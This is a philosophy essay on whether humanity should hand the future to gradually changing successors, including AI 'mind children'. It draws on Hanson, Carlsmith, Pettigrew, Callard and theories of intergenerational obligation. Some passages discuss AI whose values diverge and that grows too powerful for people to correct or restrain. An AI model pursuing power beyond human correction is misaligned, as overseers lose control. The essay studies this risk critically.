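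Such a list would identify some bad transitions. If people could no longer form and pursue plans of their own, that loss would count against the change even if they were happy. But Nussbaum wrote her list for human beings, and some of it makes little sense for an upload with no body. Posthumans might tell us that they had outgrown part of it. Nussbaum accepts that people sometimes outgrow what they once wanted. Children who want to fly like birds eventually give up the wish, and she thinks they are probably better off for it.

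Donald Bruckner goes further in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009). He argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on, and that we should judge them by whether the person endorses them on reflection. An injured athlete who takes up coaching might come to prefer it to competing. If she is still content with that preference after thinking about how it arose, we have no grounds for telling her that she is only making the best of things.

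Bruckner's test works well when a person's deeper values have stayed the same, as the athlete's have, because she can use them to judge her new preference. It works less well when the deeper values have changed too. Gandhi at the end of his series of pills might reflect carefully on murder and endorse it, and Carlsmith's suffering-maximisers would easily pass the test. Reflection can expose self-deception like the fox's, but it can't show whether the values used in reflecting are good.

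Serene Khader offers a narrower definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). For her, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and if we think the person would give it up after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. She also warns against assuming that people who settle for little can't think for themselves, since they may be getting the most they can in their circumstances.

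That warning applies to people halfway through a transition. A civil servant may be right to welcome a machine that makes her decisions if the alternative is losing her job, but welcoming it doesn't mean she approves of the situation that left her with those options. The same is true of a firm that automates to keep up with its rivals. The last part of Khader's definition is useful because it can be tested. If people kept the preference after experiencing good alternatives, we would have to stop calling it inappropriate.

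### When approval is evidence

Harman accepts some reasoning from later gladness. For example, if she works on her paper, things will go better, which is both why she should work and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is therefore a sign that she chose well. It stops being a reliable sign when something else explains it. She lists several such explanations, including misleading evidence, love for a particular person, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

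Later approval is weak evidence that a transition went well if people would also have adapted to a bad one. Suppose a transition is as likely to go badly as well, and that the people at the end would be content after 99% of good transitions and, because people adapt, 90% of bad ones. Learning that they are content then raises the chance that it went well from 50% to only about 52%. If contentment followed only 30% of bad transitions, the chance would rise to about 77%. These figures are invented, and it would take experiments to find out how readily people get used to gradual change. With the first set of figures, though, discontent would lower the chance that the transition had gone well to about 9%, so we should pay close attention if people complain about a change after they have had every opportunity to get used to it.

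Designers could make approval worthless by building it in. Hanson told Callard that it might be possible to control how machine minds develop, in a way that parents can't control their children. A company that could do this could also make minds that were pleased with whatever world they lived in. Their contentment might make their lives better, but it wouldn't help us judge whether we should have handed the world to them.

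Some theories of well-being make it hard to treat our successors' approval only as evidence that the outcome is good. On these theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, so satisfying our successors' desires would be part of what made the outcome good. But this gives us no reason to prefer change as such. If we stayed human, our descendants would have satisfied desires too, so we would have to compare the two futures. We would also have to decide whether satisfying a desire to cause suffering is good at all.

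The most useful witnesses would be people who had lived both ways and could still choose between them. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that even if nobody can imagine parenthood in advance, a woman can rationally decide whether to have a child by relying on the testimony of those who have experienced it. She also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will judge by how glad they are that their children exist. Someone considering being uploaded could avoid part of this problem by asking earlier uploads specific questions, such as what they miss, how they spend a bad day, and how many of those offered a way back took it.

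A slow transition would provide more witnesses of this kind than a sudden one, since at any time some people would remember the previous stage and others would still be in it. But they could vouch only for the steps they had lived through, and nobody at the end would remember how it began.

Hanson himself gave a good example of such witnesses. He told Callard that, by most accounts, individual lives got worse when foragers became farmers. People worked longer hours, ate a narrower diet, and lived with more disease, war and slavery. He added that when European colonists met local peoples much later, Europeans often adopted the local way of life, while far fewer locals adopted the European one. Historians might dispute the details, but if he is right, farmers could have been thankful for their farms and families for thousands of years, even though people who could try both lives tended to choose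 the other one.

Hanson uses the story to show that people who compared only the two ways of life would have missed the larger benefits that came later. He may be right about that too, but then the farmers' approval wasn't what made the change worthwhile. He also conceded to Callard that we don't know whether our ancestors would have approved of us, only that we count the results as gains. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says people mostly go along with their world as it changes and that argument seldom has much to do with it. If so, our descendants will probably approve of their world, but they would probably have approved of many others too.

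## Should those at the start judge, or those along the way?

The people who begin a transition have a different claim to judge it, because they decide whether it starts. They can decide only by the values they have, so any reason to defer to their successors' values must be one that already matters to them. Parents who save for a child whose tastes they can't predict defer in this way because they care now about the child getting what it will want.

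The argument doesn't require people to trust all their present opinions. In a stock philosophical example, a man wants to drink a glass of petrol only because he believes it is gin. A friend would help him more by knocking it out of his hand than by respecting his opinion. Similarly, people at the start could judge a transition by what they would endorse on reflection, free of such mistakes, rather than by what they think of it today.

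### Asking Aristotle

Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature, because they can't deliberate for themselves and are better off with a master. Carlsmith uses him to correct Hanson's appeal to the ancient Greeks. We are glad the Greeks didn't lock in our values, but that proves little, so Carlsmith thinks we should first ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad too. On one traditional view, Aristotle would come to agree with us if we explained to him why nobody is by nature anyone else's property. If so, and if he had made abolition impossible, he would have made a mistake by his own standards.

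There is some reason to think Aristotle would agree. His defence of slavery relied on a claim about what certain people's minds are like, and the writings of a former slave such as Frederick Douglass should have refuted it. He also wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, so seeing a modern textile factory might have helped change his mind.

This test is more permissive than an opinion poll. A transition could horrify nearly everyone today and still pass, if the horror would disappear once people understood what was happening. But some changes fail, such as the murder pill, which Gandhi refuses even though he knows exactly what it does.

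Hanson would probably reject the test, because he thinks human values have changed mainly through competition, accident and economic growth, and seldom through reasoning. If so, the Greeks might have been horrified by us however long they reflected. Carlsmith replies that the Greeks would then be an odd model to follow, since anyone who, like them, didn't control later values should expect a future that would horrify them even on reflection. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much the Greeks would object. But he also admits some discomfort about controlling later people's values, even if their world would otherwise be worthless to us.

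The test is easy to abuse. Every generation can assume that its ancestors would have accepted its views with enough explanation, and our posthuman descendants could say the same about us. To guard against this, we should insist on hearing the explanation. We can say which facts Aristotle got wrong. Someone who claims that we would welcome a civilisation without consciousness if we were wiser should likewise be able to say what we are getting wrong.

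### Where reflection leads

The test also assumes that reflection has only one possible result. Carlsmith (2021) gives several reasons to doubt this in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines a robot whose programmers wrote the goal of making paperclips into a particular place in its code. We could make the robot smarter and better informed, then check that place to confirm that its values hadn't changed. People have no such place, and their values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits and often conflict. Reflection would therefore involve sorting out their values as well as becoming better informed, and there may be many ways to sort them out.

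Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors in logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to him too. Should careful reflection include reading it? He would call its effect brainwashing before he read it and insight afterwards. The order in which people read books and meet one another might also affect which values they end up with.

Carlsmith takes the idea of full information to an extreme by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world consists of light bouncing around among tiny machines. The being says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, but it can't explain the appeal to the present Carlsmith, who could create a world of happy puppies instead. It insists that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. It may have discovered something precious, or it may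 just have become alien. A gradual succession could pose the same problem, with generations in place of stages of reflection.

Perhaps we could use a further standard to pick the right kind of reflection. But if we use the kind that people favour now, we rule out the possibility that they are mistaken about it, and they may not have a settled view. If we use the kind they would favour after reflecting, our reasoning is circular, because almost any process could produce people who approved of it. Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting system to choose the best voting system.

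He still sees some use for reflection. Hardly any of the people he could plausibly become would want to devote everything to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Beyond that, he thinks, his imagined selves can only advise him, and he has to choose which of them to trust. Reflection may therefore be better at ruling out futures than at picking one. If people today would oppose a future without consciousness under nearly every way of informing them, that would be a strong reason to avoid it. If their views on uploading varied widely with how they were informed, there would be no single initial judgment to follow.

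### How far back is the start?

It is also unclear who "those at the start" are. In *An even deeper atheism*, the essay that follows his reply to Hanson, Carlsmith considers the fear that powerful beings whose values differed even slightly from ours would create a future worth nothing to us. People who have this fear usually want humans to be in charge, but humans' values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of blissful experiences inside machines, without any contact with reality, while Yudkowsky seems to think such a future would have lost all its value. If so, we can't trust those friends with the future, and by the same reasoning each of us should distrust everyone else.

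A woman's values might never be quite the same after she reads a book, falls in love or gets indigestion. If any difference in values disqualifies a judge, she can't trust even the person she will be tomorrow. Carlsmith follows the argument to the conclusion that "this precise person-moment needs to become dictator", and notes that the moment has already passed.

The initial standpoint has no natural boundary, because people today disagree with one another and humanity will have changed a little by next year. It is sensible to disqualify a judge only for large differences, and nobody needs an exact limit to see that a woman who has read a novel has changed less than a Gandhi who has taken 95 pills. But once we allow some difference, people in the early stages of a transition may be as well qualified to judge it as those who began it.

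Carlsmith doesn't hold the view he describes. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. He also points out that people have never relied on identical values to live together. They rely partly on checks and balances, so nobody has to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. Good values need only enough power behind them to survive. A reader of the essay added that if every newcomer with different values made the rest of us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, which is hard to believe.

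### A life nobody has tried

People along the way know things that people at the start don't. The philosopher L. A. Paul explained why in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences are *epistemically transformative*, meaning you can't know what they are like until you have had them. You can't learn how durian tastes from a description. Paul calls others *personally transformative*, which Pettigrew explains in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) as meaning that they change our values. Having a first child is often both.

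Paul's most vivid example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it and that no human could understand what it is like. You can't judge in advance how good the life would be for you. You may expect to like it once you are a vampire, but you would then have a vampire's preferences.

Decision theorists usually tell people to rate each possible outcome and weight the ratings by probability. Paul objects that someone facing a transformative experience has no rating to use. One response is to treat your future rating as an unknown fact and estimate it from what has happened to other people. Paul thinks anyone who did this would defer to other people's values and become alienated from her own decision. She suggests choosing based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, thinks the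 statistical approach can work if people justify their estimates properly and don't just read them off sparse data.

The first person to consider being uploaded will have no reports from people who have already done it. Taking a transformation in steps helps, because someone who has lived with one brain implant for ten years can imagine a second better than any of us can imagine either. But the first implant may have changed the values she uses to judge the second. As people go through the transition, they learn more about the new life and may become less attached to the old one, so perhaps nobody at any stage will both understand the new life and care fully about what it replaces.

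Governments might encourage people to take these steps. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if those who receive it judge that it made them better off. According to Pettigrew, Paul and Sunstein worry that this test often goes wrong when a nudge leads to a personally transformative experience, since people then approve of the nudge only because their values have changed. A government that nudged every generation into the next stage might pass the test every time.

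### Giving everyone some weight

If neither the people at the start nor those who come later should have the only say, we could count all of them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes something like this for individuals. He had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected that parenthood might change what he valued. His solution is to treat a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves. Each self rates an option, and the option's score is the weighted average

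*V* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ,

where the *u*s are the ratings and the *w*s are weights that add up to 1. If the person isn't sure what will happen, she averages the scores again, using her present estimates of the probabilities.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is deciding whether to become a conservation officer or a police officer. She now rates conservation at 5 and the police at 3, because police work leaves little room for independence. But she knows that police training tends to make people value conformity, and that she would end up rating the job at 10. If she ignores her past selves, she should join the police as long as she gives her present self less than 5/7 of the weight.

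The same method could apply to a transition in three stages. In an invented example, people at every stage rate the result of stopping now at 6. If the transition continues, those at the start rate the result at 2, those in the middle at 7 and those at the end at 12.

| Weights (initial, intermediate, final) | Stop | Continue | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | stop |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6 | 5.5 | stop |
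| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 6 | 6.5 | continue |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 6 | 7 | continue |
| 0, 0, 1 | 6 | 12 | continue |

Moving a tenth of the weight from the first stage to the last reverses the decision, although nobody has changed their mind. If every generation got equal weight and the final stage lasted a million years, the people at the start would have almost no influence.

Equal weights also lead, in some cases, to a result Pettigrew finds monstrous. Suppose a woman could fight an oppressive regime or learn to love it. Her past, present and future selves would all rate the reformed society at 6. Her past and present selves rate the existing one at 2, but her future self, having adapted, would rate it at 15. The averages are 6 for reform and about 6.3 for adapting, so equal weights imply that she should learn to love the regime.

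To avoid this, Pettigrew suggests we may reasonably give more weight to selves whose relevant values are closer to our present ones. He also thinks past selves can deserve some weight, especially if they made sacrifices that benefit us. A later generation might have a similar reason to respect the wishes of the people who built its world. But he finds few strict rules for setting the weights, so two reasonable people could use his method and disagree about whether to continue.

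Weighting values by closeness also leaves open whose values the others should be close to. People at the start and people in the middle would each centre the weights on their own values, so the first group would probably stop the transition and the second would probably continue it. Pettigrew's method therefore needs somebody to set the weights, and the two groups could disagree about that just as they disagreed about the transition.

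### Putting values on one scale

Averaging ratings is meaningless unless they use the same scale. Pettigrew compares averaging ratings on different scales to calculating the Earth's mean temperature from Celsius readings in the northern hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the southern.

If we gave everyone's worst outcome a 0 and their best a 1, a man who kept imagining worse tortures would raise his rating of a lemon ice cream each time. Looking instead for something whose value to Aneri hasn't changed, such as eating chocolate ice cream, also fails, because she has to rate whole lives, and any life in which she eats ice cream includes a job whose value to her has changed.

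Pettigrew's own solution compares differences in how much Aneri likes things. Once she is a police officer, she might judge that her liking for police life has grown by exactly as much as she used to prefer chocolate to vanilla. Two such judgements are enough to put her old and new ratings on one scale.

But Aneri can make them only because she remembers what she used to care about. After several generations, nobody would remember. Each generation could compare its scale with its parents', but small errors would build up. If every generation overstated its ratings by 5%, the ratings would be about twice as high as they should be after fourteen generations. In the example above, halving the final rating from 12 to 6 lowers the score for continuing in the third row of the table from 6.5 to 4.7, which makes stopping the better option.

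### Learning to care

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, is serious about everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. But he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he is sure that spending time with her will gradually move his preferences towards hers. His case differs from Aneri's because he wants his values to change.

Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that our values can change gradually or abruptly, and that the change can come from within us or from outside. Averaging the ratings doesn't show which kind of change has occurred. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), argues that some gradual changes are a form of learning. Her central example is a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student doesn't yet love classical music, so she can't act from that love, but she suspects she is missing something. She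 may have to bribe herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony, but she would be disappointed if that remained her only reason to listen.

Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate something the person doesn't have yet. The student can grasp her reason now, but she regards it as an inadequate version of the one she hopes to acquire. She therefore treats her later self as the better judge of music, though she works towards becoming that person and can notice when she isn't making progress. Callard thinks people usually go through big changes like this by working at them over a long time, and seldom by a single decision, so the choice to become a parent doesn't have to be the leap that Paul describes.

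This gives intermediate judges some authority of their own. A student halfway through the course understands more than she did at the beginning and still remembers what she found difficult. The same idea explains what is wrong with Gandhi's pills. He takes them for the money and doesn't suspect that he is failing to appreciate something about murder. Someone who drifts into a new way of life, like the emigrant who kept renewing her contract, isn't aspiring to it either.

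But an aspirant can be wrong about what there is to learn. A recruit to a cult may study hard, feel ashamed of his doubts, and gradually come to see the leader as great. To him, this would feel much like learning to love Bach. To tell the two apart, we need some independent reason to think the thing is worth valuing, such as evidence that people who know the alternatives well still choose it.

Callard's account also fits a single life better than a succession. The student chooses the class and does the work, while a child born halfway through a transition grows up with the values of that stage. Parents can hope that their children will see further than they do, as some abolitionists must have, but people who try to shape their successors' values in that hope are not necessarily learning anything themselves.

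### Four rules for deciding

Suppose people could also stop partway, and that those at the start, middle and end rate this option 5, 7 and 8. The table compares four rules, counting any rating below 4 as a strong objection.

| Rule | Result in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial veto | Stop | blocks even changes that people at the start only slightly dislike |
| Final verdict | Continue | the people at the end may approve of almost any path |
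| Weighted sum | Depends on the weights | needs a common scale and someone to set the weights |
| No strong objection at any stage | Stop, or go part of the way | needs a limit for what counts as strong |

An initial veto based on present opinion would have preserved slavery in many societies, so a defensible version has to rely on what people would endorse on reflection. The final verdict has the problem Harman identified, that people can reasonably be glad of a choice that was wrong. The weighted sum takes everyone into account, but enough enthusiasm at one stage can outweigh horror at another. With equal weights, it favours continuing all the way, which the people at the start rate at 2.

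The rule against strong objections seems best suited to a choice that can't be reversed. Those at each stage only have to say what they would find intolerable, so nobody needs to compare the successors' enthusiasm with ours on a single scale. This approach also uses reflection to rule things out, which is what reflection is best for. People at the start could object to a future without consciousness, and people in the middle could object to harms nobody had foreseen.

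It has two serious problems. First, some strong objections shouldn't count. A slaveholder in 1800 would have objected strongly to abolition, so we should count only objections that would survive the sort of conversation we imagined having with Aristotle. Second, sometimes every option will meet a strong objection. The slaves of 1800 were also there at the start, and they had an overwhelming objection to things staying as they were. Similarly, stopping a transition could deny a cure to people with a fatal disease. In such cases we have to compare the objections, though comparing a few grave complaints is easier than comparing everything each generation values.

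Under this rule, beings at the final stage can't object to stopping the transition, because they would then never be born. If it continued, they could still object to how people had made them, for instance as servants. If we wait until they exist to ask them, it will be too late to choose differently, so someone at an earlier stage has to consider what they might reasonably say.

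## If each generation accepts the next, is the last one justified?

The people who start a long transition will never meet the beings at its end, but every generation meets the one that follows it. A defender of gradual change could use this to avoid the question of whose values should judge. Perhaps nobody has to judge the whole path, as long as each generation willingly hands over to successors it has raised. The argument would go like this:

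1. The first generation has a rightful place in the world.
2. Each generation raises the next, accepts it as its successor and willingly hands over its place.
3. A generation that receives its place in this way holds it as rightfully as the generation before.
4. Therefore the last generation holds its place as rightfully as the first, however different the two are.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise does most of the work. Whether it is true depends on what "accepts" means.

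Suppose accepting successors means approving of what they are like. Suppose also that each generation is 1 unit further along a scale than its parents and accepts successors up to 5 units away from itself. The first generation then accepts its descendants through the fifth generation after it but rejects the sixth, which is 6 units away. Yet every generation in between approves of its own children with 4 units to spare. Smaller steps only delay the rejection. If each generation moved half a unit, the first would accept ten generations of descendants and reject the eleventh.

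In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid raised a similar difficulty for the theory that memory makes someone the same person over time. He imagined an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy. When he was a young officer, he still remembered the flogging. The theory therefore implies that the general is the same person as the officer, and that the officer is the same person as the boy, but that the general is not the same person as the boy.

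Accepting successors could instead mean authorising them, which includes letting them choose successors of their own. Ownership works this way. If Ann sells her house to Ben and Ben sells it to Carol, Carol owns it even if Ann dislikes her. In 1974, Robert Nozick built a theory of justice on the same idea, that whatever comes about from a just starting point by just steps is itself just. On this reading, the third premise is much more plausible, and the chain can be any length.

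But Ann can sell only what belongs to her, and no generation owns the future the way she owns her house. A better comparison might be a museum whose trustees each appoint their own replacement. Every appointment could be valid, and the eighth trustee could still sell the paintings. The chain of appointments explains why she holds the office and why nobody may just remove her, but it doesn't make the sale right. In the same way, an unbroken chain might give our last successors a good claim against anyone who tried to evict them, but it would not give us a reason to start the chain.

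### Chains of love and obligation

Philosophers have mostly used chains of generations to explain why we should care about distant descendants at all. Norman Care argued in 1982 that we can't love people who have no faces and whose interests we don't know, or feel solidarity with people who can never do anything with us. A chain avoids this difficulty because each generation only has to care about people it knows.

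In 1974, John Passmore called this a chain of love. People can't love their grandchildren's grandchildren, he wrote, but in loving their grandchildren they hope that those grandchildren will have grandchildren to love. *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations, and the Idea of "Leaving the Earth No Worse"* (2019) describes a chain in which grandparents care about the third generation, which will care about the fifth, and so on indefinitely.

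On this account, nobody alive today loves our distant successors, who benefit only as a by-product. Passmore hopes specifically that our grandchildren will have someone to love. If the last humans loved the artificial children they raised, their grandparents' hope might come true, but it would not if a machine economy left them without families.

The philosopher Ernest Partridge objected that the chain seems to excuse people without children, and that love usually weakens from child to grandchild and almost disappears within a few generations. The 2019 paper answers him by changing what people pass on. Each generation should try to leave the earth no worse than it found it. Childless people can do this too, and nobody has to look beyond the next generation. This standard works well for a river, because people can compare the water they inherited with the water they leave. It is harder to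 apply to human character, because a changed generation might sincerely believe it was leaving things no worse.

Love for one's grandchildren also gives little protection against slow harms. A buried poison that leaks after 200 years will hurt nobody that people love today. The leak matters to people today only if they foresee it, because they can then expect that people 150 years from now will fear for their own grandchildren, that those people's grandparents will want to spare them this fear, and so on back to the present.

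Howarth (1992), in *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation*, gave this kind of backward reasoning a precise form. He imagines a society that lives on corn. The adults eat some of the stock and plant the rest, which grows before their children inherit it:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *n*)(*S*ₜ − *c*ₜ)

Here *S*ₜ is the stock that generation *t* inherits, *c*ₜ is what it consumes, and *n* is the growth rate. Howarth assumes that people alive at the same time, including parents and their children, should get equal shares if they would benefit equally. He also assumes it is wrong to put people in a position where they can't meet their obligations to others.

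Suppose the stock is 110 and grows by 10%. The adults can eat 10 and plant 100, which grows back to 110, so their descendants can do the same forever. If they eat 11 instead, their children can eat 11 too, and so can their grandchildren. The formula allows twenty-five generations to eat 11 each, after which the twenty-sixth inherits less than 2. But the twenty-fifth can't in good conscience leave its children to starve, so it must eat less. The twenty-fourth owes its children an equal share and the chance to do right by their own children, so it must eat less as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the first, which has to keep to 10.

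So obligation extends to the end of this chain, unlike approval in the other one, because Howarth allows no loss between generations, however small. If each generation must do at least as well by its children as by itself, the last must fare at least as well as the first. If parents could leave their children slightly less, the small losses would add up, as the units did on the scale.

The argument also withstands the philosopher Dennis Earl's objection that nobody can owe anything to someone who doesn't exist, because Howarth's first generation owes its restraint to its own children, who do exist. In *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations* (Earl 2011), Earl accepts that he has duties to his five-year-old daughter but denies that he has any to her future daughter, and he concludes that we have no obligations to future generations.

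In *The Chain of Love and Duty*, the philosopher Gheaus describes a similar chain based on parenthood. She argues that a child's prospects are adequate only if he will be able to raise children justly, should he want to, and that this requires his children to have the same opportunity. If we knowingly leave behind a world that will last only for a limited time, somebody will eventually have to choose between having no children and having children who can't justly become parents. We wrong our own children by leaving them such a world, because they can avoid passing on that choice only by not becoming parents.

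This creates a difficulty for the peaceful ending that Shiller described, in which each generation is smaller than the last or raises artificial children. Some people already talk as if that ending were near. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports that a host at a Silicon Valley dinner party congratulated his guests on being the last generation of humans who would need to think about biological reproduction, since they could upload themselves instead. On Gheaus's view, nobody would be wronged if people freely lost interest in having children, or if raising an artificial child gave them everything that parenthood offers. But people would be wronged if their parents had left them no choice. Gheaus also grants that her argument depends on generations overlapping. If new adults simply appeared as the old ones vanished, one generation might use up the world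 without any injustice to the next. Her argument therefore has little force if successors are manufactured as adults.

Howarth's chain has a similar limit. He assumes that people born at different times don't differ physically or psychologically, so we can't use the chain to compare our need for corn with our successors' need for electricity. It also requires us to provide for those who come after us, but not to approve of them or move aside for them.

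Two other philosophers allow for differences between generations and conclude that we owe our descendants less as those differences grow. Martin Golding argued in 1972 that our duties to later people depend on their sharing our moral community, and weaken as their idea of a good life departs from ours. How quickly this happens varies through history. A monk in the year 600 might have recognised the ideals of a monk seven centuries later, but been baffled by those of a banker a few centuries after that.

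Avner de-Shalit's theory (1995) is more tolerant of change. As Partridge (2001) explains in *Future Generations*, de-Shalit thinks we belong to a community that stretches across generations, held together by cultural exchange and moral similarity. Its members can disagree fiercely, provided they share enough assumptions to argue at all. Partridge gives the example of the American constitution, which its framers wrote for posterity and which judges still interpret and legislators occasionally amend. But shared assumptions change too, and de-Shalit accepts that it will eventually become questionable whether remote generations still belong to our community. He judges them by how much they have in common with us, so an unbroken line of descent is not enough.

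If Golding and de-Shalit are right, we have little obligation to make the sacrifices Shiller wants us to make for very alien successors. But we would still have a duty not to injure them. Radioactive waste would harm any being it made ill, whatever that being thought about the good life, so this duty shouldn't depend on shared ideals, though a duty to hand them our world might.

Scheffler (2018) suggests why shared ideals matter here. In *Why worry about future generations?*, he argues that our existing attachments give us reasons to want human generations to continue in conditions where people can flourish. Someone who loves music or a city, for example, wants it to outlive her. Successors who carried it on could satisfy that wish even if they looked strange. If they carried on nothing she loved, she would have no reason of this kind to want them to exist.

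### Mind children

In his Quillette essay, Hanson calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants", or "mind children", a phrase he credits to the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. He uses "genes" to mean whatever codes for a person's behaviour and that of her descendants, which he says has mostly been culture for at least ten thousand years. We are giving AIs our tendencies towards love, laughter, music, law and liberty, and he expects them to pass these on to the AIs they build. In his sense of the word, they would then be passing on our genes.

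Hanson would give AIs as much freedom as we give our grandchildren. In a conversation with the AI researcher Katja Grace, as Lantz paraphrases it, he compares strict control over AI to people in 1960 deciding what all later computers could be like. Our descendants might forget everything we care about, but our ancestors took the same risk with us. Grace objects that her descendants might gain enormous resources and change so much that she would see nothing of value in them. Hanson doubts they would be so unrecognisable. He expects AIs to carry on our old arguments, such as the one between Plato and Aristotle, and to feel strongly about them.

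*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a cultural evolution blog, argues that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance. Machines may inherit our memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another, but they won't inherit our DNA. The post adds that the gut bacteria we excrete would also count as descendants by Hanson's definition. It concludes that resistance to AI is one line of inheritance competing with another, not the evolutionary mistake Hanson claims it is.

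The post is right that there are two lines, but this settles less than either writer thinks. Adoptive parents may love their daughter as much as any parents could, though she inherits none of their DNA. It also matters little which instincts natural selection favours, since it has presumably favoured some cruel ones.

How parents raise their children matters more. They shape a child for many years and can correct her while she is still weaker than they are. Hanson thinks we train AIs in much the same way, by pressing them to act as if they shared our values until they do. Developers even have some advantages over parents, since they can test a system thousands of times before releasing it. The comparison is weaker once the child grows up. Parents can safely let go of a son partly because he will live among billions of people about as strong as he is, who can restrain him if he turns out badly.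 If a machine became too powerful for people to correct, perhaps only other machines could restrain it.

Children also share our biology. Mowshowitz told Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, that he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that filled the galaxy and had the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributed this to the way physical human beings function. If he is right, our biology limits how far our descendants' values can drift from ours. If it kept every generation within 4 units of the first on the scale, the first would accept every later generation. Without that limit, it would reject the sixth.

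Hanson thinks any such limit is very loose, because anthropologists have found that human values vary enormously. But all the cultures they studied were human, so their findings can't show how much more widely values might vary among minds without human bodies. Heavy genetic enhancement could also loosen the limit, so this objection applies to some biological successors too.

Even if each generation loved the next as parents love their children, that would not justify the last one. A woman can love her son without approving of how he lives, and she has even less reason to approve in advance of whatever his great-grandchildren will build. If people came to love an AI, they would have a reason to treat it well, but they could still refuse to leave it the world. Most people wouldn't be in a parent's position anyway, because a few companies would make the early systems and everyone else would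 have no say in how they were developed.

Hanson's own test for successors, given in Faggella's interview *Robin Hanson*, is that they must be adaptive, and it doesn't mention love. He warns that our civilisation is becoming less adaptive. Adaptiveness matters, because a lineage that can't cope with its circumstances will die out along with everything it values. But Bostrom's colonists, who give up everything worthwhile to spread faster, would easily pass this test.

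### What would make a chain stronger

Hanson is right that we can't insist on descendants who never change, but a chain of acceptance would be more convincing if the people in it could foresee where it leads. Foresight helped Gandhi with his pills, and the corn-eaters keep to 10 only because they can foresee the shortage twenty-five generations later.

Each generation could also pass on its reasons. If our distant successors could explain every change to us with the reasons that convinced people at the time, we would have much better grounds for trusting them than if they could show only that each generation had been content with the next. But explanations can get worse as people hand them down. Judges avoid this by going back to the text of a constitution instead of relying on the last judge's summary. A lineage would likewise need to keep records of what its first members cared about and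 continue to read them.

Acceptance also counts for more when people could have refused. Partridge repeats a story from the ecologist Garrett Hardin about a starving village on the Volga during the famine of 1921. The peasants would not eat the seed grain stacked in the next field. "We do not steal from the future," they said. If they had eaten it, they would have had nothing to sow, and their children would have had far fewer choices. Howarth's second assumption has a similar implication for succession. If it is wrong to leave our children unable to meet their obligations, we should not leave them unable to halt a change that endangers their own children.

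Finally, successors would also have to care about their predecessors. Passmore, Howarth and Gheaus all describe what the old owe to the young, but in a succession the old may end up depending on successors far more powerful than they are. Human ancestors from six generations back are usually dead, so they don't depend on their descendants. Machine generations could be much shorter. If a company released a new one every year, a woman who was 30 at the start would be only 36 when the sixth arrived. If a difference of 6 units were enough for her to reject that generation, it might also be enough for that generation to reject her. Even if each generation had cared about the one before, she would need the sixth to care about her directly, or laws that protected her even if it didn't.

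## Does it matter what makes values change?

People who would never hand the world to machines mostly accept that their human descendants will have different values from theirs. Hanson thinks they have no good reason to treat the two cases differently. He has made the argument in several forms since 2018, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Human values have changed enormously over history.
2. Competition and changing circumstances caused most of the change, and argument caused very little.
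3. Values will go on changing in this way without AI, with no obvious limit.
4. So our human descendants will eventually have values as foreign to us as those of AI successors.
5. Therefore people who accept such descendants have no special ground for rejecting AI successors.

Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, supports the first premise by listing changes that would upset people from the past. We no longer worship their gods, honour their family lines or defer to our elders, and we care more about romance than about duty to family. For the second, he says cultures with successful practices grew, lasted and were imitated, so their values spread whether or not anyone had argued for them. Farming rewarded different attitudes from foraging. He thinks those pressures have eased now that we are rich, and that we have partly returned to foragers' attitudes. In his view, we still obey a hierarchy at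 work, as farmers did, but travel, vote and make art in our free time, as foragers did.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) uses the argument against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In Hanson's summary, they say that someone who knew how natural selection shaped our ancestors could hardly have predicted that people would like sucralose or sex with contraception. They say we can likewise infer little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful enough to kill us. Hanson replies that this proves far too much. Culture and natural selection will reshape our human descendants too, so by the same reasoning we can't predict what they will want, and we would have to prevent any large and powerful group of changed descendants from existing.

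He also doubts that people lose all influence over a mind once its early training ends, since they might have a long period to watch its behaviour and reward what they like. He expects joy and happiness to be common among possible minds, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to be rare.

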